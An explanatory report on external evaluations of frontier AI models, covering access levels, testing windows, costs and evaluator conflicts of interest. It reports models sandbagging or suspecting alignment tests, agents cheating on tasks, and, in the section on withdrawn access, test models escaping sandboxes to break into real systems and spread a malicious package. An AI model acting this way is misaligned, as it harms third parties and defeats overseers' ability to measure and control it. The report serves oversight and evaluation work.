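# External AI model evaluations: limits of access, time and money, and conflicts of interest

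## What external evaluations are and what limits them

In an external evaluation, an organisation outside the company that built an AI model tests the model or reviews the evidence about it. The company is the developer, and the outside organisation is the external evaluator. Most of the work discussed here is pre-deployment evaluation, in which the developer lets the evaluator test an early version before the model's public release. A summary then appears in the developer's system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) or in the evaluator's own report. OpenAI has supported such work since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

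Evaluators look for abilities that people could misuse to do serious harm, such as breaking into computers. They also look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model.

### A simple dangerous-capability test

Developers and regulators want to know whether a model could help a malicious person do dangerous work with viruses. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to address that question. *Latest from the FMF* reports that the money came through a fund linked to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that publishes it and whose members develop AI.

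The simplest test of this type is an exam. An evaluator might ask the model a hundred questions about things that go wrong in a virology laboratory, of the sort that specialists answer from experience, then mark the answers against a key and compare the score with what human specialists achieve. A model that does as well as the specialists might stand in for the expert a would-be attacker lacks, which gives the developer a reason to add safeguards or hold back the release.

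The score can easily be too low. Suppose the model declines 60 of 100 questions because it was trained to refuse dangerous requests, and gets 30 of the other 40 right. It scores 30 out of 100, but it answered three quarters of the questions it attempted correctly. If that rate held for the rest, a version without refusals would score 75. Evaluators therefore often ask for a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to answer every request. The score also depends on the model's tools and how many attempts it gets. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, more tries or further training. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools and runs it through the tasks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that evaluators may test a model with less computing time, fewer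 attempts or weaker tools than later users will have. The test can then produce a false negative, meaning it misses an ability the model has.

A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, which OpenAI calls sandbagging. Detecting the test is evaluation awareness, and it can change a model's behaviour in other ways too.

Evaluations can also overstate a model's dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that a high mark on questions about pathogens may reflect good general knowledge of microbiology and be weak evidence of an ability to make a weapon. Ziosi and colleagues stress that even a sound measurement of ability is not a measurement of risk, since risk also depends on who uses the model, for what, and which safeguards are in place.

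### Why a developer's own tests are not enough

Developers run tests like this one themselves, usually under a published policy that requires the company to add protections before going further if a model crosses a given threshold of ability. The company that wants to sell the model therefore also designs the tests, scores them and decides what the results mean. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who work for evaluation organisations and have an interest in the matter, write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI companies "grade their own homework". OpenAI concedes much the same point more mildly, listing protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outsiders.

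Developers' tests can mislead even when the developers act in good faith. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outsiders who repeat these tests often find ordinary mistakes, such as an error in implementing the test, an unnoticed bias in the scoring method, or a result that changes when a prompt is reworded slightly. Reviewers of developers' safety arguments also repeatedly find companies treating a lack of evidence for a danger as proof that it doesn't exist. People close to the work are badly placed to notice these problems. The Forum adds that outside assessment should complement internal testing, not replace it, because internal teams know their systems far better. This is also why external evaluators depend so heavily on what those teams choose to tell them.

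### Three forms of external assessment

"External testing" covers quite different activities, and a reader of a system card needs to know which one took place. OpenAI distinguishes three.

In an independent evaluation, the outside organisation uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about a given ability or behaviour. OpenAI arranged such evaluations for GPT-5 on subjects including long autonomous tasks, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. The evaluators worked on early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. Some tested versions with fewer safeguards. Several could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its answer.

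In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments, and outside assessors read the methods and results, look for gaps and recommend changes. OpenAI used this kind of review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download and alter. To test whether a malicious person could retrain the model to a high level of ability in biology or hacking, OpenAI did such retraining itself and asked outside assessors to examine the work over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their comments, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a methodology review cannot catch faults that appear only when someone runs the test.

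The third form is expert probing, in which specialists use the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a structured survey. Before the releases of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel tested a helpful-only model on biological scenarios they had devised, and scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. These judgements capture practical detail that a fixed exam misses, but they are still judgements, and the developer decides how they fit into its overall assessment. OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red teaming, in which testers attack particular safeguards to see whether they hold.

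Only an independent evaluation produces new measurements by a method that the developer did not design. OpenAI did not commission one for gpt-oss because few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and skills for experiments on that scale. This shortage limited the kind of assessment that was possible before anyone discussed its content.

### Who the evaluators are

A small number of organisations do most of the work that appears in the sections below, and their legal forms differ.

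- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI agents, is a tax-exempt nonprofit with its incorporation in Delaware, as METR's *Privacy Notice* records.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of goals that its developer did not intend; it worked under a nonprofit sponsor until Apollo Research (2026) announced its change into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.
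- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave and what goes on inside them.
- SecureBio is a nonprofit biosecurity research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.
- Irregular tests and defends AI systems against hacking and misuse; it is a private company with $80 million from investors, by the account in Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*.
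- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is also a government body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

CAISI recently changed its name. Its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although assessments listed there still use the old initials. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that an executive order of late September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

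An evaluator's legal form has a limited effect on its independence. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model time from them. A government institute needs no fee from the developer but may still need its consent to test a model. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for pre-deployment evaluations, and NIST describes the centre's agreements with developers as voluntary.

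### Who sets the terms

Most of these evaluations have been voluntary, and the developer has usually set the terms. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the company largely controls the subject of the assessment, the choice of tester, the payment, which findings become public and how the results are interpreted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a similar arrangement in which developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessment goes, based on what they expect to yield useful results.

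Ziosi and colleagues reviewed studies of earlier AI audits and report that many audits described as external were hybrids, in which the developer selected and financed the assessor, defined the scope and could in some cases veto the publication of bad results. OpenAI's terms share several of these features. The company offers to pay all its assessors, and it reviews their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy before approving them. It says that payment never depends on the result. Several evaluators have published critical technical work under these or similar terms, so the approval requirement does not block all criticism. However, the company being tested still makes the final decision on what is published.

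A few US states have begun to legislate. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

### Four limits and how they combine

An evaluator's access determines what it can observe. With black-box access, it can only send the model inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access lets it see or change some of the model's internals, and white-box access lets it see and change all of them. Ziosi and colleagues judge black-box testing insufficient for a rigorous safety assessment and cite work suggesting that it detects too few risks. In an example from OpenAI, assessors who read the chain of thought identified cases of sandbagging or scheming that they might have missed from the answers alone. Access also covers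 documents, logs and the choice of checkpoint. Apollo Research argues that tests on a final checkpoint could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. When an evaluator cannot check a fact itself, it may have to settle for an attestation, the developer's formal statement that the fact is true.

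Evaluators need money for computing power and, above all, for people. Few experts know both a dangerous field and how to elicit a model's capabilities, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Only a handful of well-resourced organisations can do rigorous work.

The testing window, the time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the date its findings are due, also limits external evaluations. Kalkar and colleagues describe these deadlines as "razor-thin". The gpt-oss review took several weeks, even though the outside reviewers did not have to repeat the experiments.

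A conflict of interest is a financial, career or personal stake that gives the evaluator a reason to prefer one result. An evaluator that charges no fee can still have a conflict, because it wants access to the developer's next model. A conflict can also affect an evaluation's methods, even if it doesn't show in the conclusion. Ziosi and colleagues discuss research suggesting that developers' control over audits can shift the methods towards quick tests with countable results and away from slower investigation.

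These limits usually act together. Suppose a nonprofit has three days to find out whether a new model can break into computer networks. The developer grants white-box access, but a proper study of the model's internals would take weeks, so the team leaves that access unused and gives the model 50 hacking tasks instead. It plans five attempts at each task, for a total of 250 runs. Each run lasts four hours and the developer's system allows 20 at once, so testing would take 50 of the 72 hours available.

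On the first day, the harness fails to connect properly to the developer's system. With 48 hours left, the team no longer has time for the full plan and cuts it to two attempts per task, which takes 20 hours and leaves time to read the results. If the model has a one in five chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, with five attempts and 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, with two. The cut therefore raises the chance of a false negative on that task from about a third to nearly two thirds. The team could have kept the original plan by running 50 attempts in parallel, but it would have needed a higher limit from the developer and a larger budget.

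Suppose that, during an external evaluation, a model breaks into one well-defended system once. The evaluators' draft report says the model can do this. The developer reviews the draft before publication and replies that a single success may be a fluke, and the evaluators don't have enough runs left to check. Their director also knows that another model is due in the spring and that the developer will choose who tests it. The evaluators change the sentence to say the model "showed early signs of" the ability. Nobody has lied, and the weaker wording is defensible on the data, but a reader of the published report can't tell whether the evaluators chose it because they lacked runs or because they hoped to be invited back.

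## Settling what the evaluator may see

Before testing starts, the developer and the evaluator have to agree which version of the model the evaluator will use and what else it may see. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models it intends to release, and it provides deeper access only when the evaluation needs it. An evaluator who wants deeper access must therefore explain why the question it is trying to answer requires it.

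OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) sorts evaluation questions into three kinds: whether a model has an ability, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. To measure an ability, the evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, since an attacker may get past the safeguards. To test safeguards, the evaluator needs them as users will encounter them, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests using a model with representative safeguards. To compare models, the evaluator needs to test them all under the same conditions.

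### What each kind of access can reveal

An evaluator with no access before release can still test the public version and learn what an ordinary customer can get from it, but by then any harm may have begun. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the public version's safeguards hide the model's full capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave the evaluator with too few results for reliable statistics.

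An access agreement should cover both sources of refusals. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and they also run classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A helpful-only model lacks the trained refusals, but a classifier may still block its answers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking tests in which the Claude models ran without classifiers but kept their safety training. An evaluator that asks only for "reduced safeguards" could receive either version and mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. An evaluator that can switch the classifiers on and off can also measure how much protection they add.

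The raw chain of thought helps to explain a bad score, because it may show whether the model couldn't do the task or chose not to. It can also cast doubt on a good score. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging in a setting where the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove an ability or block the release. The model still scored between 99.6 and 100 per cent. Apollo also read the reasoning, and OpenAI reports that 52 per cent of these samples, compared with 0 per cent of the comparison samples, contained moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Apollo could not have known from the scores alone that the model may have behaved well because it suspected a test.

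Reading a model's chain of thought is useful to an evaluator only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Developers try not to train a model on the contents of its chain of thought, because this could teach it to hide its reasoning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that a fraction of its training runs had done so by accident. An outsider would struggle to detect such training from the text, so an evaluator relying on the chain of thought should also ask the developer whether any occurred.

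Log-probabilities record the probability a model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. They can let an evaluator measure how often a rare behaviour occurs without repeated trials. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who made 100 attempts would have about a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of never seeing it, and would need roughly 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If a million users asked the question, about a thousand would get the answer. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of the answer's successive words and calculate the figure of 1 in 1,000 directly. The method suits short answers that the evaluator can specify in advance, but helps much less with a long hacking task, which a model could complete in countless ways. If a model reasons before answering,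 the probabilities may also differ after each chain of thought.

Fine-tuning means training the model further, here on the evaluator's own examples. Safety training may suppress an ability without removing it, and further training can bring it back. An evaluator who can't fine-tune may miss an ability that an attacker could restore. This matters most when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or download its weights. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the AEF-1 standard for external evaluations, recommends giving evaluators this access whenever users will have it.

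The model's internals include its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and its gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the weights would alter the output. With gradients, an evaluator can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely. Activations may help expose sandbagging that leaves no trace in the chain of thought. Without internals, an evaluator is especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A team that doesn't know the trigger could send a million prompts without including it. The evidence for these methods comes from open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, so its value there is still inferred.

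To answer some questions, evaluators need documents more than deeper access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and deployed a system, including its training data, code and internal test results. If the training data contained the test questions, a high score may reflect memorization. If the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) forbids a subject, a failed answer may reflect those instructions. Internal results can also alert an evaluator to a fault in its own test harness if the developer's team got a much higher score on a similar task. OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. If accurate, the attestation ruled out a glaring discrepancy,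 but METR couldn't use it to check how OpenAI had obtained those results.

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. They combine these into three access levels, all of which assume at least 20 working days for testing.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
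|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release; checkpoints; helpful-only version; chain of thought; classifiers on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt and tools; statements about internal test results; list, design and performance of safeguards | Minor updates and models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model selects words, and the classifiers' responses | AL1 plus technical settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | Large gains in ability |
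| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards an objective the evaluator defines, and full access to the classifiers | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the design of the harness, and filter thresholds | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

AL1, the lowest access level, requires more than its description as "black-box model access and minimal information" suggests. It includes the helpful-only model and the chain of thought, which OpenAI does not provide by default, and safety-filter details that count as "substantial" information on the paper's own scale. An evaluation limited to the release version therefore falls short of AL1.

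Developers and evaluators can also use the familiar labels to mean different things. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a white-box technique, whereas Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. A developer could promise "grey-box access" and reasonably believe it had not promised fine-tuning. The agreement should therefore list the permitted methods by name.

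More of one kind of access rarely makes up for a lack of another. Even with the complete training data, an evaluator limited to queries would find a backdoor very hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues do see some room for substitution. Log-probabilities can partly compensate for a short testing window because the evaluator needs fewer samples. A large set of documents, however, is of little use to a team with no time to read it.

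Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 access today. Developers have at various times offered fine-tuning on custom data, log-probabilities and some control over sampling. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with details of the design and known weaknesses. These examples show that each element is feasible, but not that any developer has offered all of them to one evaluator. Charnock and colleagues rely on public information, and how they match the levels to "appropriate" access under the EU's code of practice is their own interpretation.

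### How far black-box tests can be trusted

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so evaluators must guess which ones matter, and they have repeatedly missed jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and backdoors. An evaluator who sees only the final output also can't tell whether the model or a filter produced a refusal. And a developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. A good score would then be little evidence of how the model answers other questions.

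Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which stands to gain from wider access, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting them. Part of it applies less now than in early 2024, when external evaluators of leading models could do little more than send queries. An evaluator with AL1 access can switch off the classifiers and read the model's reasoning, which largely solves the problem of finding where a refusal comes from. The evaluator still has no good way to search for a backdoor or for sandbagging that the model never mentions.

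*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access. Queries provide evidence about the actual system, work on any type of model and carry less risk than deeper access. The paper also claims that query results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This claim is too strong for a model that may recognise a test, as the GPT-5.5 results illustrate.

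The two papers are compatible on the main point. An evaluator should always be able to query the model, because documents and internal measurements can't replace watching what it does. If a query test finds a dangerous ability and the model's success was genuine, the developer has a problem whatever access the evaluator had. If the test finds nothing, the access matters a great deal, and a report should claim only that the ability did not appear under the conditions allowed.

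### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry about leaks, theft of the model's weights, misuse and the demands on their staff. The Frontier Model Forum holds that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and should prove that they can protect privileged access before they get it. Google made a less persuasive objection in 2021, when it told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who record the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

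Theft of the weights would be the most serious loss, and it has the most convincing remedy. The evaluator can work through an interface that runs experiments on the developer's servers and returns the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box access" when the evaluator can run any experiment but cannot copy the weights. The results can still reveal information about the model. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and structure, and activations and gradients could reveal more. The interface therefore also needs to limit what it returns and record every request.

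Secrets in documents are harder to protect because people remember what they read. Confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and accounts that expire automatically reduce the risk, but they can't make an evaluator forget one developer's methods when it starts work for another. The remaining risk is a fair reason to withhold the full recipe for the training data, but a weak one for refusing access to a helpful-only model, which reveals much less about how the developer built it.

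An evaluator's employee could also use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack. Vetting employees and recording their sessions should reduce this risk, much as it does for the developer's own staff, some of whom could do the same.

The proposals are least convincing on staff time. Charnock and colleagues recommend a dedicated contact person and common standards to cut the time spent negotiating. But each safeguard needs people to build and supervise it, and Charnock and colleagues concede that the employees with the right experience may have no time. Secure enclaves, which let an evaluator run tests on protected data without seeing it, also require everyone involved to be online at once. A developer can solve the staffing problem by hiring more people if it is willing to spend the money on outside scrutiny.

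Charnock and colleagues also point to other industries, such as banking and pharmaceuticals, where inspectors routinely see confidential material. These precedents show that the safeguards can work. But an evaluator under a voluntary agreement can only request documents that a drug inspector would usually have the legal power to demand.

### When a developer withdraws access

On 23 July 2026, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had escaped from a test, and Anthropic had begun searching its own records for anything similar. It found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six involved test environments run by Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the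 prompt incorrectly described the model as having no internet access. In one run, the model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions. It had left them off, as usual, to measure what the models could do. Testing without safeguards prevents false negatives, but here it also removed a barrier between the model and other people's computers. The security debate had mostly concerned what evaluators might do with a model, and the remedies proposed in January 2026 did little to limit the model's own actions during a test.

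Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of pre-release models on hold while it worked on new protections, and briefly paused its internal ones. It did not say when it resumed the external evaluations, but it had done so by 31 August, so the halt lasted at most 39 days. An evaluator with a testing window of a week or two could have lost the whole window.

Access came back with conditions. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to them:

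- The test runs in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies the seal before each evaluation.
- The evaluator first has the model try to break out, under close human supervision, and confirms that each task is solvable, since a model facing an impossible task may look for a way round it.
- Every prompt states which targets and actions are in scope, and gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment.
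- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that leaves the agreed scope.

These are sensible precautions after what happened, but they take up an evaluator's time and can make a test less realistic. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests so that models could fetch tools as a human attacker would. A model that needs such tools to succeed may fail in a sealed environment, which is another way a test can produce a false negative. Anthropic acknowledges that realism and safety conflict, and will consider internet access case by case if it can reliably detect and stop a model that strays.

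The institute's tests had gone wrong too. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026), published on 4 August, reports 19 events in which models exceeded the scope of an evaluation that began on 25 July. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which among other things used an access token that another company's model had left exposed. The prompt had named the permitted targets but hadn't explained how the models could use the internet. OpenAI also described a break-in at a real website during testing by Irregular, again through an unintended open connection. Irregular paused those evaluations itself. OpenAI did not announce a general halt, but promised to review how it decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what isolation, monitoring and stopping rules it expects of testers.

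Anthropic had a good reason to stop, and it stopped its own tests as well, but the episode still shows how completely an outside evaluation can depend on one company's decision. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats control over a test's design and control over the resources it needs as separate kinds of authority. In the evaluation projects it covers, most of them African, groups that controlled the design but not the resources never achieved more than partial independence. The sample was small and most of the projects were very different from pre-deployment testing of leading models, but an evaluator whose access can end suddenly is in a similar position. An access agreement can't remove this dependence, but it can state the grounds for a suspension, who decides when testing resumes, and whether the evaluator gets the lost days back.

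### Researchers without an invitation

Many people who test AI models have no agreement with the developer and use an ordinary account to look for faults in the public version. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most of the sensitive flaws. A researcher who tries to make a model produce dangerous material looks much like a customer who wants it, and the company may suspend the account without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers also fear a lawsuit.

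Suspended researchers can lose access they need for their other work. Longpre and colleagues say that some researchers therefore choose milder subjects, delay publication or share results only with close contacts. Official programmes for researchers don't fully solve the problem, because the company chooses who gets in and personal connections seem to help. Much of this evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so the harms are plausible, but the evidence doesn't show how common they are.

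"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies give researchers legal and technical protection. A company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows its vulnerability disclosure rules, and it would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, the company could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which accounts qualify, or offer a transparent appeal to researchers who lose access. The US Department of Justice adopted a related principle in 2022, when it advised prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

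Uninvited researchers have found important faults, including ways to bypass safeguards by writing in languages with little training data and to remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. A safe harbour would protect more work of this kind with little burden on the developer. It would not provide a helpful-only model, a chain of thought that the developer hides from customers, or any access before release, so it can't replace an agreed evaluation of what a model can do. A developer also can't waive anyone else's rights. If a researcher's test led a model to break into another company's website, as happened at Irregular, the developer's promise would not stop that company from suing.

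## Estimating what an evaluation costs

Once an evaluator and a developer have agreed on access, the evaluator must work out how much testing it can afford. It pays for tasks, computing, specialist staff, transcript review, security, and skilled people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. Published figures mostly cover computing, but labour can cost many times more than computing the first time an evaluator uses a new test.

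### Building tasks

Public tasks are free, but their answers may be online. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) on nine public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). In eight cases on one benchmark, they found that an agent had looked up the answer instead of working it out. Private tasks avoid this problem, but someone has to write them.

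In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure how well a model plans machine-learning experiments and learns from the results. They estimate that the eight tasks took an average of 30 hours each to design and implement. At an assumed $100 an hour, the eight tasks cost $24,000, and a hundred would cost $300,000. Jaffe and Sherburn don't release the tasks, because later models could be trained on them.

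A set of tasks also becomes less useful as models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR has warned since May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To measure stronger models, it needs longer tasks and people to attempt them.

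### Paying people to attempt the same tasks

A model's score of 40 per cent means little until the evaluator knows how well people do, and the cost of measuring that depends on which people are tested. ARC Prize, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, recruited about 500 members of the public. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the pay as $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game completed. If each person attended one session, the total would be $57,500 before bonuses.

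Experts cost more, and they may need time to prepare. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience and paid each for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, a total of 96 to 384 hours before anyone started a task. The best model they tested cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the average expert.

METR has published the largest figures for this kind of work. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it collected more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which would cost about $253,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years' experience on average. It bases a task's length only on successful attempts, so it also pays for many hours that it can't use in the measurement. On the main part of the task set, 286 of about 460 attempts succeeded.

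An evaluator that saves money on the human participants a model is compared with can make the model look more dangerous than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, warns that participants who make little effort set an artificially low bar for the model. It therefore asks reports to state how much time participants had, what resources they could use and how the evaluator motivated them.

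The missing human data would cost the most to collect for long tasks. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's suite grew to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

Suppose METR filled the gap by collecting three successful attempts at each of the other 26 tasks. If each attempt took 12 hours and 60 per cent succeeded, it would need 130 attempts and 1,560 hours, which would cost roughly $156,000 at $100 an hour. With the other assumptions unchanged, ten new tasks that each take a person a month (160 hours) would need 50 attempts and 8,000 hours, or roughly $800,000. METR would also have to find people with the right skills who could each spare a month.

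### Running the model

Kapoor and colleagues made 21,730 runs with nine models for about $40,000, an average of $1.84 per run. Testing one model cost an average of $13 on the cheapest benchmark and over $450 on the most expensive, which involved navigating websites. They did not test one of the models on the web benchmark because they expected that to cost about $20,000.

Later figures are similar for short tasks and much higher for long ones. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a cost of over $2,200 for a single pass through one software benchmark with the most expensive of three models. ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, cost between $17,332 and $49,791 each. These tests differ too much to show how fast prices are rising, but they show that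 an evaluator can't use an old average to budget for a new test.

Reducing a model's reasoning doesn't always make an evaluation cheaper. With ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,098 at the highest reasoning effort, and 35.2 per cent for $49,791 with reasoning switched off. With a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing long conversations, one run scored 99.9 per cent for $18,817. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2025 that more reasoning failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and that one combination of model and harness cost nine times as much as another for a difference of two percentage points.

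An evaluator therefore has to pay for trial runs to find settings that show what a model can do. ARC Prize tried six effort levels with two harnesses, and the costs it lists add up to about $358,500. An evaluator that could afford only the standard harness would have reported a score of at most 62.7 per cent.

*EarlyEval* proposes to save money by stopping a run once a separate program can predict the outcome with enough confidence. In trials on three benchmarks, this substantially reduced the computing needed and largely preserved the success rates and rankings. The method seems sensible for comparing ordinary products, but in a test for dangerous abilities, a run that looks hopeless and then succeeds may be the most important result, and early stopping could end that run before it succeeds.

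### Staff, transcripts and security

Setting up and running the tests takes specialist staff. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. METR's staff arrange secure access to each unreleased model, fix technical faults, choose a harness and try it on a small set of tasks. They then launch about 1,000 runs, six for each task, and often have to restart some because the equipment or a task fails.

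Somebody must then read through the runs. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues studied, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40 per cent of failed tasks. Some of those failures may reflect the test more than the model. Kapoor and colleagues also discovered, only after paying for the runs, that one harness contained examples from the benchmark itself, and they had to discard the results. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks.

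AI models can do much of the transcript reading. Jaffe and Sherburn use one to audit every run for cheating, then check each flagged submission themselves. METR searches transcripts with language models, by keyword and by hand, and several people review the runs flagged as suspicious. The human work grows with the number of flagged runs, which an evaluator can't know when setting the budget.

Security is a continuing expense for any organisation that handles unreleased models, and few prices for it are public. METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier that year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR investigated with outside security consultants and believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator has to pay for such an investigation even when it finds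 no serious loss.

An evaluator must turn new funding into staff and equipment before it can test more models. METR warned in its time-horizon results that limited capacity kept it from testing every notable model. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months to cover all its work, but it still has to hire and train people to expand its testing.

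### How the budget changed a result

A test in September 2026 shows how much a score can depend on spending. The research organisation Epoch AI asked models to prove or disprove 68 mathematical problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. The proofs had to be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time. A full run could therefore cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300).

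A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI also tried GPT-6 Astra on the same problems with larger budgets, repeated attempts and changes to the harness. Across all attempts, the model solved 5 problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, give the cost of each success:

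| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so a test with a $300 limit would have missed them all. A higher limit alone might not have been enough, since two of the three problems were solved in only one of three attempts. Because Epoch AI changed the budget, the number of attempts and the harness together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

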